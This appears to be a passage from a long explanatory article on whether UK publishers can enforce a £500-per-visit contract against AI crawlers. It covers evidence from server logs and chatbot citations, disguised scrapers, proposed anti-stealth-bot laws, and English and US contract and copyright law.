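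A second rule gives better protection to publishers that send invoices. The CMA imposed it on 17 June, two days after MOW made its claim, and it takes effect on 17 December 2026. The *Fair ranking CR notice* prohibits Google from considering whether a publisher "has exercised contractual or statutory rights against Google" when it ranks or presents ordinary search results. The wording looks broad enough to stop Google from penalising a publisher after the rule takes effect for invoices it sent before then.

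Google could reply that it never agreed to the contract, so the publisher had no contractual right to exercise. The publisher would then have to rely on Google's general duty to use objective criteria. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* connect these criteria to the relevance and quality of results. An invoice does not affect the quality of a bicycle review, even if the publisher was wrong to send it.

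The case would be harder if Google stopped crawling the site. Because the contract treats every visit as acceptance, Google could say that it could decline the terms only by staying away. The fair ranking notice requires Google to offer a dispute process to publishers that it has manually excluded from its index, but does not expressly oblige it to index every site. The publisher could argue that Google stopped crawling in response to the claim for payment, but it would get no search traffic from Google in the meantime.

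The fair ranking rule also covers only results shown to people in the UK, so a British site with many American readers could lose ranking in the United States without Google breaking the rule. Both requirements apply only to Google, so if a publisher bills Microsoft for using its articles in an AI product, neither prevents Microsoft from dropping the site from Bing.

Adding the link is therefore low-risk for most publishers, but invoicing Google is riskier, especially before 17 December. A publisher that plans to invoice Google should first save several months of search rankings and traffic data by country. If its rankings then drop, it can send the figures to the CMA, which accepts comments by email or through trade associations.

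## Proving which company took the content

To claim the £500, a publisher must show that a named company, or someone acting for it, accessed the site after the terms went live. The publisher must also show that the fee waiver did not cover the visit, or that the company lost the waiver by what it did afterwards. An English civil court decides on the balance of probabilities, so the publisher's account only has to be more likely than not. The contract presumes that the publisher's count is right, but this presumption applies only if the contract binds the company.

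A publisher can trace an AI system's output back to its site, as MOW recommends, or start from the visits in its server logs. The logs usually give better evidence. Both methods are harder to use when an operator disguises its bot or an AI company buys the content from someone else.

### Asking a chatbot what the publisher says

MOW's test takes a minute and needs no technical knowledge. According to MediaCat, the publisher asks a chatbot what the publication says about a topic. If the answer cites the publication, the publisher treats the citation as a breach and invoices the chatbot's owner.

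A citation shows at most that the company got hold of something the publisher wrote. Suppose ChatGPT correctly reports the verdict of a phone review from 2024. The model may have learned it in training, before the contract existed. OpenAI's search crawler may have collected the page during a free visit. A syndication partner may have supplied the article under a licence, or another website may have quoted the verdict.

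An AI company may also get the text from an archive. Common Crawl, a non-profit, stores copies of web pages that AI companies have used for training. Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported in April that 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, had opted out of the archive. If a company took an article from the archive, the publisher's log would include a visit from Common Crawl but none from the company.

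The citation may also be wrong. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. They sometimes credited a syndicated or copied version instead of the original. Later in 2025, for the European Broadcasting Union and BBC study *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers about the news from four AI assistants. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 per cent of the answers.

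Both studies tested models that the companies have since replaced, and the current ones may well do better. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar also set an unusually hard task, since people rarely ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt. But a company defending a £500 claim only has to cast doubt on one answer, and the wording of MOW's question makes that easier. A chatbot asked what a site thinks of a vacuum cleaner may give a plausible summary of the site's review without ever having processed it.

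The publisher's question can also cause the visit, because a chatbot that doesn't already have the article may fetch the page to answer. The publisher would then be billing the company for a visit the publisher requested. The company could argue that the publisher had consented, and a judge would probably have some sympathy for that argument.

A publisher can reduce these problems by asking about a recent article without naming itself, then checking the answer for a fact that appears nowhere else. It should save the exact question, the full answer with its links, the time, the model's name and whether web search was on. It should also repeat the question from a fresh account, because a chatbot's answers vary and may draw on earlier conversations. It can then check its logs for visits from before its first question.

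Asking an AI product about a recent article works best against Google's AI Overviews. Google runs its own crawler and search index, so a summary that links to a week-old article and repeats its findings is good evidence that Google copied the page and used it for more than search. The server log alone isn't enough to prove the second use, because the same Google crawler collects pages for both search and AI Overviews.

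### What a server log can show

A web server normally records every request in a log. Each entry gives the time, the page, the internet address the request came from and a code showing whether the server delivered the page. It also includes the "user agent", a line of text that the visitor's software sends to identify itself. An entry might show that a program identifying itself as GPTBot requested a review at 2.14 am on 6 October and received it.

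The user agent, the name a scraper gives when it requests a page, is weak evidence of which company sent it. A scraper can call itself GPTBot or Googlebot by changing one setting. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) describes scrapers that pretend to be human readers or Google's bot. A publisher that relies on the user agent alone could invoice a company that never visited its site.

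A crawler's internet address is harder to fake than its name. OpenAI, Google and some other operators publish lists of the addresses their crawlers use. An impostor can call itself GPTBot, but if it also fakes an OpenAI address, the server replies to that address and the impostor ordinarily can't get the page. If the name and the address both match, the visit almost certainly came from the company's systems. Companies change their lists, so the publisher should save a copy on the day of the visit.

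Engineers are also developing Web Bot Auth, a system that lets bots prove their identity with cryptography. The operator publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. The bot signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published one. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which browses websites on a user's behalf, has signed its requests since 2025. A valid signature would be strong evidence, since only someone with the secret key could have made it. But operators that want to stay anonymous won't sign their requests, and ordinary server logs don't include signatures, so the publisher or its security provider has to arrange to keep them.

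Identifying the bot also helps to show whether the visit was free, because operators say what their main crawlers are for.

| Name in the log, if verified | What the operator uses it for | What the visit does for a claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Collecting text that may train OpenAI's models | Strong evidence of a visit outside the waiver |
| ChatGPT-User | Fetching a page when a ChatGPT user's question calls for it | Strong evidence of a visit, but OpenAI may say the user made it |
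| OAI-SearchBot | Building the index for ChatGPT's search feature | Possibly free, so the publisher needs evidence of further use |
| Googlebot | Search, including AI Overviews | Free unless the publisher can show AI use |
| CCBot | Building Common Crawl's archive | Evidence against Common Crawl, but not against companies that use the archive |
| An ordinary browser name | Unknown | Little use without other evidence |

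Under the contract's wording, a verified visit from GPTBot could be enough evidence, even without a chatbot's answer. The visit shows that OpenAI accessed the site and, according to the company's own documentation, its purpose was not to index pages for search. OpenAI would struggle to deny the visit, though it could still dispute that it had agreed to the terms.

ChatGPT-User is a harder case. OpenAI tells website owners that its users initiate these visits, so it could argue that the real visitor was a person reading at home for pleasure, who owes nothing. The publisher's best answer is that OpenAI's computers requested the page and its commercial product summarized it, while the contract waives the fee for reading tools only if they deliver the content unaltered.

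Many sites use a network such as Cloudflare, which stores copies of pages and delivers them to visitors itself, so the publisher's own server logs may not include every visit. The network's logs would show the missing visits, but the publisher may have to pay for the detailed version or download it before the network deletes it. The publisher should also separate blocked requests from successful ones. The contract's definition of access includes requesting a page, but a judge is unlikely to award £500 for a page that the server refused to send.

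### Bots that ignore robots.txt or hide their operators

Most figures on how often crawlers ignore robots.txt come from companies that sell protection against them. Tollbit reported that 13.26 per cent of AI bot requests to its customers' sites ignored the file in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3 per cent in the last quarter of 2024. It compared the requests it recorded with the pages that each site's file disallowed. Its customers are publishers worried about bots, so they may not be typical, and it can count only the bots it recognises. The 12.2 million violations by OpenAI that Dicker cited in 2026, also from Tollbit, are a total, not a rate.

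Fastly, which also sells protection from bots, found that bots made up 49 per cent of web traffic and that 99 per cent of bot traffic was unwanted or unverifiable, Tobitt reported in June 2026. The 99 per cent figure doesn't measure how many bots ignore robots.txt, because Fastly's category includes bots that impersonate legitimate services, and a bot may be unverifiable without having broken any instruction.

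Kim and colleagues (2025) provide an academic check on the vendors in *Scrapers Selectively Respect Robots.txt Directives*. They put different versions of robots.txt on their university's websites and studied 130 self-declared bots over 40 days. The bots complied less often as the instructions became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. University websites may attract different bots from a review site. But if a bot never opens robots.txt, it never downloads the MOW contract notice in it, and the publisher has to rely on the page footer.

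Bots that hide their identity are harder to trace to a company than bots that openly disobey a site's rules. Cloudflare tried to identify one in August 2025. It set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, told all bots to stay out, and then asked the AI search engine Perplexity about them. Perplexity's answers contained details from the sites. Cloudflare also reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests arrived from software posing as an ordinary Chrome browser, at IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Perplexity disputed the findings and said Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for its own.

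Cloudflare sells bot-blocking services and can observe traffic across millions of websites. A publisher with one website would have much more trouble tracing a disguised visitor. It could ask an English court to order a hosting company to identify the customer behind an IP address, but the application would cost many times the £500 at stake.

### The trade in scraped pages

Some AI companies pay other companies to scrape content for them. The ten third-party scrapers that Dicker named to Ponsford include Exa, Scrapeless, Bright Data and Oxylabs. Some other names in the printed list look misheard. "Zen Rose" is probably ZenRows and "Gina AI" is probably Jina AI. An invoice would need the registered company name. Dicker uses Cloudflare and Tollbit to catalogue the bots, and by June 2026 had been recording their details for some months.

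Exa runs a search engine for AI systems. Bright Data and Oxylabs sell scraping tools and access to "residential proxies", which send a customer's requests through home internet connections so that they look like visits from ordinary readers. The publisher's log would then show someone's broadband address and nothing that identifies the scraper or its customer. According to Tobitt, media consultant Matthew Scott Goldstein has put the trade at $1 billion, using figures from a company called Mordor.

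Two lawsuits filed against Brave, the browser and search company, in New York on 2 November 2026 concern this kind of resale. The New York Times filed the first, and the publishers of the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and the New York Daily News filed the second hours later. *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the allegations that Brave has copied more than 30 billion web pages into its search index and sells AI companies access through its Search API. Both complaints name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as customers. Brave says in its marketing that customers commonly use the service "in training and grounding several of the Web's biggest large language models".

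The publishers also say that Brave has never disclosed the name of its crawler, so they can't block it by name. The Times says it repeatedly asked Brave to stop using its journalism. Brave says it does what every search engine does, according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026). The court has not ruled on any of this. News Corp is also suing Brave.

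In these cases, the newspapers sued Brave, not the AI companies. Their claims include copyright infringement and getting around technical protections, and the three regional papers added unjust enrichment. The cases don't test MOW's contract, but the allegations illustrate why a citation in a chatbot's answer may lead a publisher to sue the wrong company. If Perplexity bought a Times article from Brave, it could cite the article accurately without ever having visited the Times website.

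### Whom to invoice when a middleman made the copy

The safest company to pursue is the one that visited the site. It requested the page, so it is an Accessing Party on any reading of the contract, and the log is evidence of that request. The AI company can argue that it never visited the site or had a chance to see the terms, even though the contract is written to cover "indirect" access.

The case against the AI company is stronger if it told the middleman to fetch the page. In English law an agent can bind a company to a contract, so the publisher could argue that the middleman was acting as the AI company's agent. Repeated visits by the middleman within seconds of users questioning the company's chatbot would support that argument, although a supplier can carry out a customer's order without being its agent. The argument is much weaker if the AI company bought results from an index that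 the middleman had already built for many customers.

If a publisher found its own article through Brave's public search page, that would suggest Brave had copied it, but search indexing is free under the contract. The publisher could also pay for a search through Brave's API, which Novaknown says costs $5 per 1,000 searches, and keep a record of the article appearing in the results. If it had published the article after adopting the contract, the record would be evidence that Brave had copied the article since then and was supplying it to paying customers. Brave could still say that the API is just another way of running a search engine. At $5 per 1,000, Brave would have to sell more than 100,000 searches to cover one £500 fee.

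If the publisher can't tell who made the copy, it is better to write to the AI company before invoicing it. The letter could identify the AI answer and ask where the company got the article. The company may ignore the letter, or it may name a supplier. If the publisher invoices the wrong company first, that company's lawyers could cite the mistake as careless billing when contesting later claims.

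*Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that a US judge refused to dismiss Reddit's case against Perplexity. The judge found it plausible that Perplexity conspired to obtain Reddit's material through third-party scrapers that bypassed access controls. Plausibility is a low threshold, and the claim isn't for a contractual debt, but smaller publishers could adapt a test that Reddit included in its evidence. Reddit says it created a post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and that Perplexity was reproducing its contents within hours.

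### Proposed laws against disguised bots

Publishers in Britain and New York are asking for laws that would make bot operators identify themselves. In Britain, UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026) would make operators declare who they are, how to contact them and what they intend to do with the content. It also provides for a register of operators. The Conservative MP Damian Hinds introduced the bill in June 2026 after working with the News Media Association, the newspaper industry's trade body.

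This would give a publisher a name for the invoice, and a declared purpose such as AI training would show that the visit fell outside the waiver. But the bill is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law without government support. The House of Commons was due to debate it at second reading on 16 October 2026. Tobitt (2026) reported that day in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* that senior figures at eight national newspapers were still urging the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back it.

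New York's bill, the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, has gone further. The state legislature passed it on 5 June 2026, but as of 13 October it was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, according to Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) in *Web Scraping Digest*. Crawlers visiting news sites would have to give an accurate user agent, the name of the company behind them and every use it might make of the content. The bill would also prohibit operators from using an undisclosed crawler in a way that burdens a news site or causes it economic harm. Penalties would run up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

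A British site would qualify if it had 1,000 monthly users in New York and met the bill's definition of a news source, even without an office there. Publishers probably could not sue under the law. Martinez and colleagues found no right for them to do so and say that only the state's attorney general could enforce it. Tobitt reported in June that publishers would be able to recover damages, but the account by Martinez and colleagues is more recent and goes through the bill's provisions in detail.

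But the bill would let publishers obtain subpoenas, without first filing a lawsuit, to make internet companies identify suspected violators. It doesn't appear to limit how publishers use the names, so a British publisher might be able to use New York's procedure to find out whom to invoice in England.

Civil liberties groups want Governor Hochul to reject the bill, arguing in a letter that it "harms free expression" (Alajaji and Noble, 2026, *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul*). The bill's definition of a crawler is broad, covering any software that accesses a website. A similar federal bill, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, reached the House of Representatives in July.

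### A worked example

Suppose a camera review site adopts the contract on 1 September. On 5 October it publishes a review of a new camera, including a test that nobody else has run. The battery lasted 3 hours 47 minutes while filming at minus 12°C. The site chose an unusual test so that it could recognise the result elsewhere. The result has to be true, because a made-up figure would mislead readers and damage the site's credibility in court.

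On 8 October, the log shows ChatGPT-User requesting the review from an IP address on OpenAI's published list. On 15 October, someone at the site asks ChatGPT how long the camera's battery lasts at minus 12°C, without mentioning the site. ChatGPT answers 3 hours 47 minutes and links to the review.

The dated copies of the terms and the article prove that the contract was in place first. OpenAI could hardly dispute the dates, though it could deny that it agreed to anything. Because the article did not exist before 5 October, the publisher can rule out training data collected before then as the source.

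The log entry and the saved address list prove that OpenAI's systems fetched the page. The log is a text file, so OpenAI might question whether the publisher altered it. A matching record from Cloudflare or another outside company would help answer that. OpenAI's better argument is that one of its users asked for the page for personal reading, and the publisher cannot find out who that user was.

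The matching figure shows that ChatGPT was drawing on the review. If every whole-minute result between two and six hours were equally likely, a guess would be right about once in 240 times. The chance of guessing two independent results would be one in 57,600. OpenAI would therefore do better to dispute where the figure came from. By 15 October, another website might have repeated it, or a search company might have sold OpenAI a copy.

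The lyrics website Genius hid a pattern in its lyrics by alternating straight and curly apostrophes. In 2019, it said it had found the pattern in lyrics on Google's search pages. Google replied that it licensed its lyrics from other companies. The pattern was good evidence that someone had copied Genius, but it could not show that Google had done it.

The camera site can guard against this by searching for the figure elsewhere and saving the results before it questions ChatGPT. It could also show OpenAI's bots a slightly different sentence from the one other visitors see, so that the wording of an answer identifies the copy it came from. It should show Google's search crawler the same sentence as its readers, because Google penalises sites that show its crawler different content.

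The publisher should invoice OpenAI for the visit on 8 October. If the log contains another fetch seconds after the publisher's question on 15 October, that entry is useful evidence of how ChatGPT found the answer. The publisher should leave that visit off the bill because its own question prompted it.

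## Whether an AI company is bound by terms it never agreed to

English law lets a company enter a contract without reading it. A judge looks at how each side's words and conduct would appear to a reasonable observer, not at what either side privately wanted. For the Search-Only Contract to bind an AI company, the publisher must show that it made an offer on its site with reasonable notice of the terms, and that the company accepted by visiting. Each side must also have given something of value, and both must appear to have intended to be legally bound.

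Lawyers use "browsewrap" for website terms that treat use of the site as agreement, and "clickwrap" for terms the visitor accepts by ticking a box or pressing a button. MOW's contract is browsewrap. Osborne Clarke's *Disputing actions on a website* warned that without an act of agreement there is "still room for argument" about whether a site's terms have any legal effect. No English appeal court appears to have settled the question.

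### Offer and notice

The leading English case on contract terms presented by a machine began in 1964, when Francis Thornton drove into an automatic car park in London. A notice outside listed the charges, and a machine issued a ticket that referred in small print to conditions displayed on the premises. One of those conditions excluded liability for injuries to customers. Thornton was severely injured when he came back for his car, and the car park company relied on that condition to deny liability.

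In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce a car park's exclusion clause against a customer. Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of an automatic machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready for use, and the customer accepts by using it, so terms on a ticket issued afterwards come too late. The other two judges did not decide exactly when the contract was formed, but Lord Justice Megaw also required notice of the terms at or before that moment.

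If a web server is treated like the ticket machine, the publisher makes an offer by making articles available with a notice of the price, and the AI company accepts it when its crawler requests an article. An AI company would answer that a public website is nothing like a ticket machine, because it sends pages free to almost anyone who requests them. Only the notice puts those pages up for sale, so the company must have had fair warning before it took the article.

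A footer link comes too late, like Thornton's ticket, because it arrives with the article. Robots.txt is a better place for the notice, since a compliant crawler opens it first. However, clause 4.1 treats any request to the site as acceptance, so a company would owe £500 even if its crawler opened robots.txt, found the notice and left. A judge is very unlikely to accept that. The publisher should rely only on requests for articles that came after the company had a chance to read the notice. It would lose little in fees by doing so, because each fee covers 24 hours and the company owes a new one if its crawler returns the next day.

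The Court of Appeal first considered how standard terms become part of an online contract in *Joan Parker-Grennan v Camelot UK Lotteries Limited* (2024). Parker-Grennan had paid £5 to play an online National Lottery game. Because of a software error, the screen showed matching numbers for a £1 million prize, but under Camelot's rules she had won £10. Lady Justice Andrews held that a trader only has to take reasonable steps to bring its terms to the customer's attention, and that a hyperlink can be enough. She rejected the argument that Camelot should have made players scroll through the terms before accepting them, but warned that terms might not be accessible enough if the customer had to follow too many links to find them.

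This gives a publisher only limited support. Parker-Grennan would have lost on the meaning of the game's rules anyway, so the court did not need to decide the point about notice, and it declined to lay down general principles. She had also clicked "I Accept". In her case against Camelot and Thornton's against the car park, the parties disputed which terms the contract included, not whether one existed. An AI company would deny that it had any contract.

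Both judgments also require more notice for unusual or burdensome terms. Lord Denning thought the car park's condition needed red ink "with a red hand pointing to it". A £500 charge for opening a page that other people read for free is unusual, so the publisher should put the figure in the robots.txt comment and the footer rather than behind a link.

### Acceptance by visiting

People often accept contracts by conduct. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the Supreme Court treated a driver who left his car beside prominent signs as having made a contract with the parking company. A publisher would say that an AI company likewise accepts a site's terms when its crawler visits.

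The AI company's best argument comes from *The Aramis* (1989), a shipping case in which the Court of Appeal refused to infer a contract from conduct when the parties might have acted the same way without one. OpenAI's bots were visiting Trusted Reviews long before the site adopted the contract, and Ponsford reported that AI bots kept coming after Dicker added the terms. This is evidence that the visits had nothing to do with the terms, though a publisher might take it as proof that the companies are ignoring them.

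The publisher can reply that nobody wrote down an offer in *The Aramis*, whereas the Search-Only Contract states which conduct counts as acceptance. The publisher can add that most drivers would have parked in the same place without the sign. The reply is fair, but works only if the company had proper notice.

The company can also argue that the publisher told it to keep out. In a 2016 county court case, *Parking Control Management v Bull*, a district judge held that a sign forbidding parking offered drivers nothing to accept, so they had made no contract to pay. The decision does not bind other judges, but it makes sense. Trusted Reviews blocks ChatGPT-User in its robots.txt file, and clause 7.1 of the contract prohibits scraping without written authorisation. OpenAI could argue that ignoring these prohibitions may be trespass but does not create a contract to pay.

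Letting the bot in does not solve the problem, because the company can then say it had permission. The safest course is to state expressly that AI crawlers may enter for £500 a day. Clause 4.3 comes close to this by charging for every Access Event, but prohibitions elsewhere in the contract make the offer less clear.

The requirement that each side give something of value, which lawyers call consideration, should cause the publisher less trouble. The publisher supplies an article and the company promises to pay for access. The company may object that it received only what everybody else gets free, but English courts require only that the other side gave something in return for the price, not that the price was fair. The objection is stronger when the terms arrived with the article, because a promise to pay for something already delivered is generally not binding.

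English courts usually presume that businesses intend their agreements to be legally binding. But the publisher must first show that there was an agreement, and the AI company would say that nobody sends out a crawler intending to make millions of contracts. The publisher can point to AI companies' own practice. OpenAI, for example, says in its terms of use that people agree to them by using its services. The comparison is imperfect because most of OpenAI's customers also open an account, but it makes it harder for the AI company to argue that nobody takes such terms seriously.

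### What the Ryanair cases decided

The closest rulings on scraping come from Ryanair's long campaign against travel websites that copy its fares. In *Ryanair Ltd v Billigfluege.De GmbH* (2010), a German price-comparison company argued in the Irish High Court that Ryanair had imposed its terms unilaterally, without acceptance or consideration. Mr Justice Hanna disagreed because Ryanair had linked prominently to its terms, the German company had used the site for its own business, and the flight information was good consideration. TJ McIntyre, an Irish legal academic, wrote on his blog in 2010 that it appeared to be the first Irish ruling on whether website terms were enforceable.

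Hanna's findings are very helpful to publishers, but he was deciding only whether the Irish courts could hear the case. He said the validity of the contract might still have to be decided later, and that Ryanair did not yet have to prove it if the German company had agreed to Irish jurisdiction. The Irish Supreme Court upheld the jurisdiction rulings in this and related cases in 2015, according to the legal digest Decisis.

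Ryanair's later cases mostly involve clickwrap. In *Ryanair dac v SC Vola.ro srl*, another jurisdiction dispute, the Irish High Court found in 2019 that clicking to agree was a well-known practice in that trade. In 2023 the same court granted an injunction against Flightbox, a Polish company, reasoning that nobody could obtain the fares without agreeing to Ryanair's terms. But Flightbox had not formally defended the case, and Mason Hayes & Curran's *Screen-scraping* notes that a default judgment does not ordinarily decide the merits.

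Skyscanner did defend itself in *Ryanair Designated Activity Company v Skyscanner Ltd* (2022). The Irish Court of Appeal thought that Ryanair had a strong claim under its terms "in the abstract", especially because Skyscanner had known about them throughout and had not explained how it got the data. The court still refused a temporary injunction, partly because Skyscanner had raised a serious argument that Ryanair was abusing a dominant position. That defence would be of little use against a small publisher such as Trusted Reviews, which does not dominate any market.

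Irish judgments do not bind English courts, though an English judge may find them persuasive. The jurisdiction rulings also applied EU rules that England no longer uses. Of these cases, only *Billigfluege* clearly relies on hyperlinked terms that users did not have to click to accept. A publisher could copy Ryanair's later system by putting an "I agree" button in front of its articles, but this would annoy readers and could keep out search crawlers.

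### A crawler that reads no terms

A crawler's inability to understand a contract does not by itself free its owner from the terms. The car park in *Thornton* made contracts through a machine with no attendant present, and a company that sends out software to collect articles should be responsible for what the software does. It is harder to decide whose knowledge matters. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trades made by computer programs, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew. An English court might similarly look at what the engineers who configure a crawler know. If they know that robots.txt files can contain terms and have set the software to skip those terms, the company can hardly complain that it had no chance to read them.

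Atkinson (2025) goes further in *Putting GenAI on Notice*, arguing that under US law a company has actual notice of terms prohibiting scraping when its bot copies the page of terms. But it is doubtful that anyone at the company knows about the terms, because a company that downloads billions of pages has a great deal of text that none of its employees has read.

An English publisher needs to prove only that it gave reasonable notice of the terms, not that anyone read them. Whether notice is reasonable depends partly on how hard it would be to respond, and no company could have lawyers read separate terms for every website. MOW's standard text makes responding easier, because a company can read it once and program its crawler to recognise the link. Only 31 sites used the contract at its launch, so a judge might think it too obscure for a crawler operator to have looked for. That argument will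 weaken if thousands of sites adopt the contract.

In *Vine v London Borough of Waltham Forest* (2000), the Court of Appeal ordered the council to refund the £108.68 that Marina Vine had paid after a contractor clamped her car in a private parking space, because she had not consented to clamping. Vine had pulled in because she felt ill, and the trial judge found that she had not noticed the warning sign, which was on the wall of the next bay, beyond a parked Range Rover. The case concerned trespass to her car, whereas contract law does not require that a person has actually seen the notice. The court added that a judge will normally infer that a driver knew about a sign posted where drivers are bound to see it. For a crawler operator, the nearest equivalent to such a sign is probably robots.txt.

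A letter avoids most of these problems. The publisher can write to the AI company's registered office, enclose the contract, list its websites, state the price and give a date from which it will charge. It should add that the company can avoid the fee by not visiting. After that, the company cannot plausibly deny knowing about the terms. An invoice that includes the terms also gives notice, but only for later visits, not for those it bills. English law does not ordinarily treat silence as agreement, so if the company doesn't reply, the publisher has to argue that it accepted the terms by visiting again.

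The company may reply that it rejects the terms, and then keep crawling. An American court faced this in a dispute between two ticket sellers, described in the case note *Ticketmaster Corp. v. Tickets.com, Inc*. Ticketmaster sued in 2000 to stop Tickets.com from sending automated programs to its event pages, and eventually narrowed its case to trespass, copyright and contract. Ticketmaster had sent Tickets.com its conditions of use, and Tickets.com had replied that it did not accept them. In 2003 the judge still let the contract claim proceed. He thought a company that knew the conditions and kept using the site might have agreed to them, but he did not decide whether Tickets.com had.

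An English judge could rule either way. If a driver tells a car park attendant that he won't pay and then parks anyway, most people would expect him to owe the posted charge, because he had no other right to park there. An AI company would argue that it does have another right to visit the publisher's site, because anyone may request a public web page. The judge would then have to decide whether the publisher was entitled to exclude the company. If it was, continued crawling would look much more like acceptance of the publisher's terms.

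If the company defends the claim, a publisher that relies only on a robots.txt comment and a footer link will probably lose. Its chances are much better, perhaps close to even, for visits made after it sends the company a clear letter, because the company then knows the price and can choose to stay away.

### Whether a contract can forbid what copyright allows

If the contract does bind the company, it can restrict some uses that copyright law permits. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 15 January 2015*, in Ryanair v PR Aviation, concerned PR Aviation's price-comparison site, which took Ryanair's flight data by automated means. A Dutch appeal court had found that neither copyright nor the separate right for makers of databases protected the data. PR Aviation argued that EU database law still gave it a right to use the data, which Ryanair could not remove by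 contract. The Court of Justice held that the law's protections for users apply only to protected databases. The owner of an unprotected database can therefore restrict its use by contract, subject to national law.

English judges still generally follow EU judgments from before 2021 on UK laws derived from EU law, although the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court can depart from them. But in the PR Aviation case, the Court of Justice left the validity of the contract to national law and did not decide that browsewrap is binding. Visitors to Ryanair's site had to tick a box to accept its terms. Pinsent Masons wrote that the company PR Aviation "would be bound" by those terms, which goes further than the court's decision.

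For a publisher, the ruling supports charging for facts that copyright does not protect, such as a phone's measured battery life. But the publisher may have less freedom to restrict the use of data if the database right protects it. An archive of product reviews may well qualify for that right, because the publisher has invested heavily in obtaining and checking the contents. Under the UK's 1997 database regulations, a lawful user of a protected database may take "insubstantial parts" for any purpose, and a term that prevents this is void. Clause 8.2 in the Helicopter Investor copy of the contract prohibits taking even insubstantial parts. The ban is probably void for one battery-life figure from thousands of reviews, though a user who copies repeatedly and systematically can lose this protection.

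UK copyright law also has exceptions that let people copy without permission in certain circumstances. Parliament has barred contracts from overriding some of these exceptions but not others.

| Exception | What it permits | Can a contract forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary copies (section 28A) | Brief copies that form part of a technical process | Yes |
| Research and private study (section 29) | Fair copying for private study or non-commercial research | No |
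| Text and data analysis (section 29A) | Copying for computer analysis in non-commercial research | No |
| Criticism, review and news reporting (section 30) | Fair use for these purposes, usually with acknowledgement | Yes |
| Quotation (also section 30) | Fair quotation, no longer than its purpose requires, usually with acknowledgement | No |
| Parody, caricature and pastiche (section 30A) | Fair use for these purposes | No |

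Quotation is probably the most useful of these exceptions for a commercial AI company. If a chatbot quotes one sentence of a review and credits the site, the company could argue that the quotation is fair and that clause 4.1.1, which bans reproduction without written permission, is unenforceable to that extent. The publisher would reply that the £500 is a charge for access, not quotation. That reply works against a crawler whose visit was never free, but less well against a search engine that loses its fee waiver because of the quotation, since the charge then penalises something the law allows. The exception would not cover copying the full article to train a model.

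In December 2024, the government proposed a much broader exception that would have let companies copy works for commercial AI training unless the owner had opted out. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not create this exception, but it required ministers to report on copyright and AI. In their March 2026 report, ministers no longer favoured it. If Parliament returned to the idea, publishers using the contract would need to check whether the new exception overrode contrary terms, as section 29A does.

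A contract can also apply to copying abroad, and the £500 does not depend on where a company keeps its computers. UK copyright, by contrast, generally covers copying in the UK. During its 2025 trial against Stability AI, Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability's image model because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK.

### Why American law matters, and how it differs

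The contract specifies English law, and an English court would normally use English law to decide whether a contract exists. But an American AI company might try to rely on its own country's law to show that it did not consent. The Rome I Regulation, which the UK kept after Brexit, allows this if applying English law to the company's conduct would be unreasonable.

American courts have often refused to enforce browsewrap against consumers. In *Specht v Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court held that people who downloaded free software had not agreed to terms further down the page. In *Nguyen v Barnes & Noble* (2014), another held that a link to the terms on every page was not enough without further notice. Courts have been more willing to enforce terms against companies that know them. In *Register.com v Verio* (2004), a company used software to query a database of website owners every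 day. The terms appeared only after each query, but the company admitted that it knew them. The court compared the company to a visitor who keeps taking apples from a roadside stall after seeing the price. An AI company that keeps crawling after receiving a letter is in a similar position.

Another obstacle in the United States is "pre-emption", under which federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including some contract claims, that cover the same ground. In *X Corp v Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued a scraping company for breaching its terms by copying and selling public posts. Judge William Alsup dismissed the complaint. X's users, not X, own the copyright in their posts, and he thought X was trying to set up a private copyright system that conflicted with the federal one.

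This reasoning applies less clearly to publishers, which usually own their articles or have a licence for them. But a judge could still tell a publisher to bring a copyright claim instead. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a contract claim by the lyrics website Genius against Google because Genius's terms against copying duplicated copyright. The Search-Only Contract includes a promise to pay, and some American courts have allowed contract claims that depend on such a promise. English law has no equivalent general rule against contract claims that duplicate copyright, which is one good reason for the campaign to sue in England.

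In December 2025, a federal judge in New York rejected the American publisher Ziff Davis's argument that OpenAI's GPTBot had broken the federal ban on bypassing technical protections by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt instructions. The judge compared the file to a sign asking people to "keep off the grass", which does not control access to a lawn. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the ruling covers only this part of copyright law and leaves open whether robots.txt instructions are binding in other ways. The ruling does less harm to MOW's plan than to publishers who hoped robots.txt would count as a technical protection, because a sign can give notice of a price without stopping anyone.

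Penske's failed antitrust case against Google, over the old exchange of content for traffic, is even less relevant. Penske's legal theory needed an actual agreement, and according to Rijo, Judge Mehta wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement". He did so while acknowledging the effect on people "whose content Google takes and repurposes without compensation".

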